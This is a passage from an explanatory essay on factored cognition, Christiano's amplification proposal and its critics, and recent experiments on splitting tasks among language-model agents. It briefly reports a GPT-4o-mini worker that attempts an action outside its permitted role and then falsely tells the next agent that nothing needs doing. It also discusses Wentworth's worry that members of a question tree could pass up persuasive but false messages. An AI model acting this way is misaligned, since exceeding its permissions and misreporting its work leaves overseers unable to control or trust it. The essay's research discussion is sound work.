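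The most ambitious proposal of this kind is factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction by the research organisation Ought, which ran experiments on the idea, describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. A person or a language model receives a question and has a short time to answer it. If the question is too hard, they replace it with smaller ones and pass these to others, who may do the same. Each then combines the answers they get back and returns the result to whoever asked.

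The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a simple example. Someone asks an assistant whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the assistant doesn't know. The person then asks how to measure solubility, and the assistant says it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Next the person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). These answers show that sugar is between five and six times as soluble. The assistant could answer all three smaller questions but not the original one.

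Each small question should be self-contained, so that a member can answer it without knowing its purpose. Someone might work on part of a physics problem without realising it. Unlike employees of an ordinary company, who have some idea of the product, members need no briefing, so the group can be enormous. If every member asks two questions and there are twenty levels below the first person, the tree contains 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 people. At ten minutes each, they do about forty years of work.

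Christiano wanted such groups for AI safety. Developers would form a group from many copies of a weak but trustworthy assistant, train a new assistant to give the group's answers quickly, then form a group from copies of the new one, and so on. The plan fails if the groups are no more capable than their members.

### Two billion years of arithmetic

Christiano's reasons for optimism appear in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In this account, a large enough tree can do whatever one person could do by thinking for a very long time, because each member can make some progress, write it down and ask another to continue. If the tree can do the work of one person who thinks for years, it can also do the work of a team of such people, then of a company, and eventually all the mental work in an economy the size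 of the United States.

The other main reason is that difficult insights are chains of easier ones. Even in mathematical research, which looks hard to divide, a stuck member can ask others for possible lines of attack and have someone try each. Finding a line of attack may itself divide into listing the problem's features and asking whether anyone has solved a problem that shares them.

Many limited solvers can equal one able solver only if each is capable enough. Christiano thinks chimpanzees could not reach arbitrarily complex ideas however long they reflected, but that most people above some threshold of intelligence could. Zhu illustrates the claim with Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes a person 100 times slower.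 Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion.

The exact numbers are guesses, but the argument requires only that each is finite, which is the point in dispute. If a person with an IQ of 160 can have an idea in a year that a person with an IQ of 140 would never have, the chain breaks. Even if it holds, 2 billion years of work come to about 100 trillion ten-minute turns, a million times as much labour as the abler person would need. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges that his approach seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

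### Yudkowsky's one-day agents

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a group of limited solvers could never do. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky responds by describing clever agents that each live for a single day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization.

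Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks that accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the network's adjustable numbers change. For a network with a million of these numbers, the full table of changes in slope, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. The method gets much of the table's benefit without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose this method because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any picture would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, or that such a person would come up with one that did.

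Yudkowsky thinks the group could succeed only by carrying out, step by step, the instructions of a capable AI program that none of its members understands. They would be like the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters but doesn't know the language. Yudkowsky sees this as above all a safety problem, because good people can't steer a project towards good ends if they don't know what it is doing.

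A crowd of people with pencils and enough time can execute any program a computer can. If the only aim is to solve the problem, they don't need to understand the program. But somebody has to find the program first, and as with the Towers of Hanoi, being able to follow a rule doesn't help people discover it. Yudkowsky suspects that a group of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day might never invent fire or the wheel.

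In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that a group can do no better than one person who thinks for an unlimited time, but expects that even people who each have little time will eventually arrive at good enough answers. He describes their disagreement as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposes to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI systems of 2018.

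In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that a group can divide among its members any knowledge it can state formally. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one member can be responsible for the first and another for the second, and nobody needs to hold the whole theory in mind. In his view, intuition is mainly a faster way to reach what formal steps would also reach. But he had already described a case he found hard, in which people who have never encountered calculus, each working for one day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them can learn the theory in a day, yet together they have to explain it correctly.

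He also conceded that some abilities can't be divided. A person may have a learned skill that works only when they take in the whole input at once, as when a fluent speaker judges whether a sentence sounds right. Nobody can extract such a skill by asking that person small questions, so the group would have to learn it from scratch.

### A week each or ten minutes each

Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who think for a week each, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The reader he was debating thought they could probably match that scientist, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they blindly executed a program.

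Both groups have plenty of labour, about 1,900 years in the first and 190 in the second. The difference comes from the time it takes to catch up. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have several days to add something, while a scientist with ten minutes may never catch up.

Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of new work, and each person has ten minutes, including the time spent reading what others have done. If reading takes five minutes, the group needs 12 people and two hours of labour. If reading takes nine minutes, it needs 60 people and ten hours. If reading takes all ten, the group never finishes, however many people join. A group of limited solvers can therefore fail even when each member could have solved the problem alone, given about an hour. Self-contained questions are meant to prevent this by keeping the reading short however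 large the project becomes.

In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he replied that progress on easier questions, including some in physics, had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

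### Programming in ten-minute turns

One early experiment tested roughly this situation. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two web applications for research with people. In Mosaic, participants had to work through a tree of questions and answers. Relay didn't require a tree, so that researchers could see how people divide a problem on their own.

The Relay experiment ran from September to November 2018 and used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short computer program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and code. The chain of players ended when someone calculated the right answer, which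 the website could confirm automatically.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, working a combined 48 hours. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. At 90 minutes each, that player would solve 32 problems in 48 hours.

That comparison is unfair to the relay, though. The organisers ran no control group of people working alone, and many chains stopped early for lack of players. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players. The players also had little practice at leaving useful notes. The organisers concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

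The individual chains are more informative. Players solved one problem in three attempts by quickly building on what they found. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and didn't solve it, probably because of a single wrong line in the code that kept track of a number's digits. The website showed whether an answer was wrong but not which line caused the error, and each player's ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it.

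One player recalled making the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the whole problem. At other times, the player's turn ended before they had finished reading a ten-page document. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

Another participant told the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, more bluntly, that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating one another's work, and that eventually someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted before anyone played that this might happen on the easier problems. If the account is right, some of the successes came from passing a problem around until it reached an able solver,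 which is a good use for a crowd but still requires that solver.

The experiment is still only weak evidence against factored cognition. Each player inherited the whole problem and everyone's notes, whereas most members of a tree would see one short question. The player who wrote the prime-number test had a task like that and did it well. But somebody had to notice that the problem needed such a test, and the players had no reliable way to create such tasks for one another.

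### Crowds that did better

The same organisation later tested tasks that really were self-contained. Its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false claims, because they depended on a step that was implausible by itself. But the researchers had already divided the arguments into steps, so the experiment tested only whether people can check small parts.

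Early results from language models were also somewhat encouraging. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* describes experiments in which GPT-3, now a very old model, used decomposition to do complex arithmetic that it couldn't do otherwise. Arithmetic is a favourable case, since schoolchildren learn how to break it into steps.

Larger crowds have done well under easier conditions. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted a research problem on his blog and invited others to help solve it. This began a series of collaborations called the Polymath Project. Contributors could follow the whole discussion and spend as long on it as they liked. In a programming contest run by the software company MathWorks, each entry becomes public immediately, and other contestants often improve the best ones. They can do this without fully understanding an entry, by changing one part and measuring whether the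 program got faster.

Polymath let its members come to understand the whole problem over time, and the contest had a verifier that could detect small improvements. The relay had neither. Such successes show that many people can contribute to one solution, but they do not show that people with ten minutes each could have solved Gowers's problem.

### One part that nobody can divide

In 2022 Wentworth made a broader argument against relying on this approach, though he presented it as a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions, not as his considered judgement. He granted that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argued that a group of limited solvers can handle any problem only if it can keep dividing each one until every piece is small enough for one member. A single piece that is too big for any member and that nobody can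 divide will stop the whole project.

Rare failures matter in a large project, just as a small error rate matters in a long task. If each subproblem independently has a 99% chance of being manageable, the chance that all 1,000 subproblems in a project are manageable is about 0.004%.

The argument is convincing against a method that never lets anyone work on more than a small piece, but much weaker against a group that mixes limited and able solvers. If one part in a hundred resists division, the group can give that part to an able solver and leave the other 99 to the limited ones, or look for a different division that avoids it. So the calculation shows that a large project will probably need an able solver at some point, but not that it needs one throughout.

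Wentworth supports his pessimism with examples from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. He expects the two of them to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would write alone. He argues that people have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to solve this problem, and still have no good general solution.

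An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten people who designed better devices than any member could have designed alone. They did this by constantly explaining their work to each other, until each understood much of what the others did. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, and only someone who knew about both would have thought of it. The engineer was sure that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who had good reason to look for better ways to divide the work.

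One critic replied that groups achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly all start-up companies worth more than $100 million when sold have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that this doesn't settle the matter, because some of those employees may have done very large parts of the work, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Another participant estimated, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. On that estimate, 100 people produce ten times as much as one, so they can match someone ten times as productive, but each member does only a tenth of what they would do alone.

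### Companies and copies

Companies may be a poor guide to what a group of identical AI systems could do. Wei Dai, who has often commented on Christiano's plans, pointed out that economists trace most of the inefficiency in firms and markets to people who want different things. Employees exaggerate their achievements, sellers hide defects, and some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. Copies that shared a goal would have no reason to behave like this, and they would also supply almost unlimited free labour. Dai is sceptical of Christiano's plan too, but he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why these two advantages wouldn't be enough.

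Wentworth replied that even people who want the same thing have trouble working out who should do what. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Prices, for example, convey information about costs as well as aligning incentives.

Another participant supported this with the example of a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating over which activities were safe enough. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. This ended most of the negotiations, though nobody had been acting selfishly. The example also shows that a good method can remove a coordination problem, which supports Christiano's view.

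Wentworth also worries that a large tree would select for persuasive messages. A member far down might ignore their question and send up an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If one member in 10,000 did this, the tree of two million people would contain about 210 such messages. Members would pass on the most convincing ones, whether or not they were true. Voting would not help if a persuasive mistake became the most common answer. The danger may be greater in a tree of identical copies, since an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool the next.

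Shah thought copies also had an advantage in training. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so training takes more work as the company grows. Developers who use one model for every position need to work out and teach a procedure only once, so they can make it much more elaborate. Wentworth accepted this point but wanted someone to test it on people first. He was less impressed by the number of copies, because the problems of real bureaucracies seem to get worse with size.

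Shah expected that a group of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, and he was most confident about modest numbers. Wentworth also thought that a small team of his own copies would do far better than he does, though he didn't expect the team to use very many of them. So they disagree mainly about very large groups, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### Kwa's model of a minimum ability

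Christiano's claim that people above some threshold can eventually solve anything has a mathematical counterpart in a toy model by Thomas Kwa. In this model, a task consists of n steps that a solver must complete in order. For each step the solver knows Q approaches and always takes the fastest. Kwa calls Q the solver's cognitive power. The time X that an approach takes is random, with

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x > 1.

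Every approach takes at least one unit of time, and a smaller α makes very long times more common. With α = 0.25, an approach has a 10% chance of taking more than 10,000 units.

A step takes longer than x only if all Q approaches do. If their times are independent, the probability of that is

(x^(−α))^Q = x^(−αQ).

The mean time for a step is the area under this curve from 1 to infinity, plus 1 for the first unit, which every approach needs:

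1 + ∫ x^(−αQ) dx = 1 + 1/(αQ − 1) = αQ/(αQ − 1).

This holds only if αQ is greater than 1. Otherwise the area is infinite, and so is the mean. With α = 0.25, the threshold is at Q = 4. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Approaches known (Q) | αQ | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| 4 | 1 | Infinite |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.1 |

The solver can still finish when the mean time is infinite. With Q = 2, half of all steps take less than four units, but a few take so long that they account for most of the total time. A longer task is likely to contain even longer steps, so a task with ten times as many steps typically takes about 100 times as long, compared with about ten times as long above the threshold. Far above the threshold, extra ability saves little time, since going from 8 approaches to 40 cuts it by less than half.

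If real problems were like this, both sides of the dispute over ability would be partly right. A small increase in ability would make long tasks feasible for a solver below the threshold, while above it a modest solver with enough time could do whatever a brilliant one can, as Christiano expects of people.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The sharp threshold comes from the tail of the distribution, the part that describes very long times. Kwa defends heavy tails, in which extreme values are fairly common, with the example of inventing a fast way to sort a list. One method might come to mind easily, another might take ten times as long to devise, and most ideas don't work at all. He also notes that a crossword clue may take him a second or more than an hour. These examples make it plausible that times vary enormously, but not that their mean is infinite. Kwa thinks many other heavy-tailed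 distributions would give the same result, but a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, would not. Its times can also range from seconds to years, but its mean is finite for every solver.

A slow but certain fallback also removes the threshold. Suppose any solver can finish any step within 10,000 units, for instance by an exhaustive search. With α = 0.25, the mean is 199 units for the solver with two approaches and 4.6 for the solver with five. The weaker solver is about 43 times slower, a serious handicap, but cheap labour might make up for it.

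In the model, the steps are also independent and Q is fixed. In practice, a solver who doesn't know calculus will get stuck at every step that requires it, so failures are correlated. Solving one step may also teach the solver an approach that works on later ones. A solver who starts with three approaches and learns two more has crossed the threshold without any change in general ability. Kwa's Q therefore reflects the approaches a solver knows as much as its intelligence.

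For groups, the most important omission is that solvers can share approaches. Suppose three solvers each know two approaches, all different, and work on the same step at the same time. As soon as one finishes, the others adopt the result and all three go on to the next step. Each solver alone is below the threshold, with an infinite mean time per step. Together they have six approaches, so αQ = 1.5 and the mean time falls to three units. Each step therefore takes the group nine units of labour, compared with three for a single solver who knows all six approaches.

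To match one able solver, limited solvers have to share their progress after every step. If each works through the whole task alone and the group takes the first solution, the time still grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The solvers also have to know different approaches. If copies of one solver all think of the same two approaches, the group has only those two, however many copies there are.

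## Information lost between the parts

Solvers usually share their progress as a summary that is much shorter than the work, so whoever does the next part doesn't see all of that work. Suppose an analyst reports that a company's profits rose by 10% but doesn't mention that the rise came from selling a building. A colleague who uses the figure to forecast next year's profits will get them wrong and have no reason to suspect it. The more the parts of a problem depend on one another, the more likely such omissions are to matter.

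Researchers can measure this loss with language models, because the same model can do a task alone or as several agents that send each other messages.

### Five ways to organise the same model

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe the first version of the largest such experiment, which their team, led from Google, published in December 2025. It covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and a revision in 2026 raised the number to 260. The team used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared five arrangements:

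- A single agent does the whole task and can see all its earlier work.
- Independent agents work separately, and the software joins their results at the end without comparing them.
- In a centralised system, an orchestrator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised system, the agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other directly.

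The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each of the six benchmarks, then the relative change with the best and worst of the four multi-agent arrangements.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best multi-agent | Worst multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
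| WorkBench | Office software | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The best arrangement of agents on financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the worst on PlanCraft lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using several agents was close to zero.

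The team's records of individual attempts suggest why the two extremes differ so much. In one finance task, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effect on its operations. None needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator could combine their short reports. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised system assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

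Messages also use up a limited token budget. In the study, each arrangement had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which works out at about 670 tokens per turn. A centralised system took 27.7 turns, at about 170 tokens each, and a hybrid one took 44.3, at about 110. If a task needs one long, connected piece of reasoning, breaking it into such short pieces is likely to hurt performance.

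### The 45% rule

The team also fitted an equation that predicts the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the arrangement. Two of its terms determine whether more agents help. If P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P.

The equation predicts that adding agents will have no effect at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, and that it will help below that point and do harm above it. The rule correctly predicted the direction for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. But each pair had only 20 tasks, so its scores were uncertain by about 20 points either way, and the team counted whichever of the four multi-agent arrangements had done best.

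The exact threshold is very uncertain, because the estimate of 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, and either end would move the threshold a long way. The second term was no longer statistically significant once the team accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate remained a strong predictor of success, but that means only that tasks which are easy for one agent tend to be easy for several.

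The rule also doesn't predict how large a gain will be. Single agents scored between 31% and 35% on three of the benchmarks, yet the best multi-agent gains were 80.8%, 9.2% and 1.7%. The size of the gain evidently depends more on how well the task divides than on how badly a single agent does.

The full equation accounts for only 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373), down from 51% in the earlier version with four benchmarks. A simpler equation that uses only the model's general score, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate add very little.

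An equation that predicts scores poorly can still rank the options well. Kim and Liu's team reports that theirs picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a method that used only the model's capability. However, the held-back cases came from benchmarks that the equation had already seen. The result therefore shows that someone who has results for a type of task can use the equation to choose an arrangement for another model on it, but not that the equation works for a new type of task. Even on BrowseComp-Plus, a familiar benchmark, it wrongly recommended the hybrid system as the best arrangement for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

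### Errors that nobody checks

The experiment's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator kept the figure to 4.4. Kim and Liu explain this figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. Independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.2, so the 17.2 does not compare how often they gave wrong answers. The team estimated it from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It did not help to predict success once the equation included the other measurements.

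Agents in the independent arrangement overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% in the centralised one. The independent arrangement had no check like MAKER's vote on every move, so one agent's mistake went straight into the combined result. Checking by the central orchestrator raised the average success rate from 37.0% to 46.3%, but this only made up for the loss from dividing the work, since single agents, which had no messages to check, averaged 46.6%.

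### What a message leaves out

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (July 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They first prove that a multi-agent system with unlimited messages can reproduce any single agent. The single agent's work can be divided at any points into stretches, with a different worker for each. The first worker receives the whole task and, when it finishes its stretch, sends the next worker everything it has read, thought and done. The second worker is then in the position the single agent would have been in, so it can continue in the same way. Each later worker can do the same, so the system reaches the same final answer as the single agent.

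Any advantage or disadvantage of isolating the workers must therefore come from what the messages leave out. Leaving things out can help, because a model may be distracted by pages of irrelevant earlier work. It can also do harm, because the next worker may need something on those pages. Yu and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the gain at each handover:

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ.

The symbols mean the following:

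- M is the first worker's full context, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results.
- m is the message it sends to the next worker.
- H(M | m) is the amount of information in M that the next worker cannot recover from m. In other words, it is the amount of context that the message removes.
- Δ is the amount of relevant information lost. It is what M reveals about the result the next worker should produce, minus what m reveals about it, given that worker's own instructions.
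- β is the importance of relevant information compared with brevity. Yu and colleagues assume that it is larger for more capable models, which can pick out what they need from a long context.

The formula comes from giving each arrangement a penalty equal to the amount of context it passes on minus β times the relevant information in that context. Passing on everything has a penalty of H(M) − βI(M), where I(M) is the relevant information in M. Passing on only the message has a penalty of H(M) − H(M | m) − βI(m). The first penalty minus the second is H(M | m) − βΔ, where Δ = I(M) − I(m).

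Suppose the full context contains 1,000 bits and the message keeps 50, removing 950. If the message loses 2 relevant bits and β is 100, the gain is 950 − 200 = 750. For a more capable model with a β of 1,000, the gain is 950 − 2,000 = −1,050, so the message that helps the weaker model hurts this one. If the message loses nothing relevant, Δ is 0 and the gain can't be negative for any model.

This formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Yu and colleagues did not measure β, and they judged from each task's structure how much information its messages would have to carry. The gain is also a difference between theoretical costs, so it can suggest whether the success rate will rise or fall, but not by how much.

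### An egg, a deadline and a budget

In the household tasks, which come from a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, workers only need to send each other very short messages. A typical task is to put a heated egg in the fridge. One worker explores the rooms and reports where the egg is, for instance "egg 2, found at: countertop 1". The other picks it up, heats it and puts it in the fridge, and doesn't need the history of the search.

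One office request was to check whether a website had received more than 10 visits on any day since mid-September and, if so, to create a task for a colleague, due "next Friday". The date was Thursday, 30 November 2023, and the benchmark counted 8 December as the correct deadline. One worker could only look things up, and the other could only make changes. With GPT-4o-mini, the first worker found the right date but then tried to create the task itself. When the software blocked this, the first worker told the second that no action was needed. With the stronger Qwen3.5-27B, the first worker took "next Friday" to mean 1 December and entered that date in a form that had no space for the original words or the current date. The second worker had instructions to trust the form, so it created the task with the wrong deadline. Both models got it right when the whole history stayed visible.

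The second failure began with a mistake rather than an omission, but the message left out the evidence that would have let anyone notice the mistake.

In a third case, the models had to plan a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for at most $1,400. Yu and colleagues withheld the budget from the workers who chose the transport, hotel, meals and sights. Qwen3.5-27B stayed within the limit when it could see the full context but planned a trip costing $1,599 when it worked through messages. This loss reflects how the work was divided as much as the task itself, since telling each worker the limit would have taken only a few words. But that probably wouldn't have been enough, because the amount available for the hotel also depends on what the other workers spend.

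### Dividing a task without hiding anything

Unlike a single agent, a multi-agent system usually splits the task into stages and hides most of the earlier work from the agent that does the next stage. Yu and colleagues separated these two effects with a control that used the same stages and roles as the multi-agent system but kept the whole history visible. They measured the effect of splitting the task by comparing the control with an ordinary single agent, and the effect of replacing the history with messages by comparing it with the multi-agent system.

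They made 18 comparisons of the second kind, using three models and six measures from five benchmarks. The table shows how many points the multi-agent system scored above or below the control.

| Task | What messages must carry | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Very little | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collecting facts from the web | Nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
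| Trips: common-sense checks | Very little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Products, prices and options | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Trips: budget and other fixed limits | Details of the whole plan | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Office tasks | Many exact details | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Messages helped in all nine comparisons where they needed to convey little information, but in only four of the other nine. The strongest model gained less than GPT-4o-mini on every task except the office ones, and its performance fell sharply on planning trips with fixed limits. This pattern fits the formula well, although many of the differences are small and the weakest model almost never produced a valid trip plan under any arrangement.

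The control also shows that gains from messages can be misleading. On the household tasks, with worked examples in the instructions, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 85.1% of the time as an ordinary single agent. Splitting the task while keeping the history visible reduced this to 67.9%, and replacing the history with messages raised it to 83.6%. The table lists this as a gain of 15.7 points, but it only recovered most of the 17.2 points lost by splitting the task. The multi-agent system did better than an ordinary single agent in ten of the 18 cases, worse in seven and equally well in one.

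On trips with fixed limits, splitting the task raised the strongest model's success rate from 43.3% to 48.9%, but replacing the history with messages lowered it to 25.6%. Someone who compared only the single agent with the multi-agent system would conclude that the task shouldn't be divided, even though the division itself helped.

Yu and colleagues also deliberately removed useful details from messages. Without the object's location and condition, success on household tasks fell by 1.5 points for each of the weaker models and by 5.2 points for the strongest, which is consistent with the formula. In the shopping tasks, though, leaving out prices and other details lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance by 7.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by only 1.0, so more capable models do not always lose more when information is missing.

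### Serving a customer

Yang and Shi (2026) have since put the 45% rule to a harder test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They gave models customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In their multi-agent system, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database, and a third advised on policy. Over a whole conversation, the system could use about five or six times as many tokens as a single agent typically needed.

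The multi-agent system did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the multi-agent system scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, it caught up in one of these two cases, using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens, but still scored 10 points lower in the other. When a different model played the customer, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the multi-agent system, so the results depend partly on the simulated customer.

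Much of the trouble came from the kind of loss that Yu and colleagues describe. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, because only the database agent had them. Only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Some named tools that didn't exist, and others used the wrong labels for the data. The database agent refused or sent back 41% of the orders. In a small trial that let the orchestrator read the descriptions, the share that went through rose to 72%. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change, so their results don't rule out a better-designed multi-agent system.

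They also ran a control similar to Yu and colleagues', in which one agent went through the same cycle of planning and reviewing but kept everything in a single context. On telephone support with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the multi-agent system. The harm therefore came from dividing the work between agents or from hiding the tool descriptions, not from the extra planning.

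### A temporary aid or a tool for harder tasks

In several studies, weaker models gained more from dividing the work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares arrangements on 729 tasks in business software. A separate planner helped weaker models a little, and the benefit shrank as models improved. The paper concludes that division mainly makes up for a model's trouble with complex tasks. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that require combining several facts, in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent systems with the same token budget.

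Yang and Shi warn that researchers often compare the gain from adding agents with the single agent's score in the same test, which makes the gain appear to shrink as scores rise even when its true size never changes. If the single agent gets lucky, its score is too high and the gain looks too small, while bad luck has the opposite effect. For example, if luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in single-agent scores, a constant gain will appear to fall by two points for every ten-point rise in the score. The 45% rule is vulnerable to this problem, especially where it rests on only 20 tasks per pair. Yang and Shi avoided it by measuring each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. Their best estimate was that the gain falls as ability rises, but it was so uncertain that the gain might also stay the same or grow.

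Yu and colleagues ranked the models in advance, so their results don't depend on that comparison. Together with the business-software tests, these results make it likely that dividing a given task often loses its value as models improve, at least when the main benefit of division is to keep irrelevant material away from the model.

That could make division a temporary aid, or it could shift its use to harder tasks. The 45% rule suggests the second, since it concerns how well a model does on a given task, not its general ability. A better model may no longer need help with financial analysis but still fail alone at something harder. Kim and Liu's team found some support for this in the three newer models, all more capable by the team's measure than any in the main experiment. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best multi-agent arrangement raised the score of GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from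 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Kim and Liu go further, writing that "smarter models don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it". The title of the journal version, which Yang and Shi cite, is less favorable to multi-agent systems: *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

A task that is hard for a single agent doesn't necessarily become easier with several. Qwen3.5-27B met the fixed limits on trips only 43.3% of the time when working alone, and the multi-agent system met them much less often. Both of Yang and Shi's low-scoring cases support this. Dividing harder tasks will remain useful only if someone can split them into parts that can work with short messages. The parts of harder tasks may well depend more on one another, in which case such divisions would become rarer as models improve.

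Some reasons for dividing work have little to do with a model's weaknesses. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, division is easiest to justify when the agents really differ, for instance in the model they use, the data they are allowed to see or the expertise that others can check. In *The Wealth of Agents* (2026), adding one agent to a system made up of several developers' agents raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 53%, although the new agent scored only 19% alone. A better model might still make that agent unnecessary, but it would have to acquire the skill that agent added, not just get better at reading long contexts.

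None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Testing whether those models still need tasks to be divided would require tasks that they fail alone. Some of these tasks would need parts that can be coordinated through short messages, and others would need parts that depend on each other throughout.

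## Hard mathematics solved by AI in 2026

AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematics problems in 2026. These problems are a harder test than the benchmarks used to study agent teams, because many able people had already failed to solve them. A solution supports decomposition if it came from dividing the work well or reusing a known method, and general ability if it came from a more able model. These causes are hard to separate because developers often introduced a stronger model and a larger organisation at the same time.

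### Ten thousand agents on one problem

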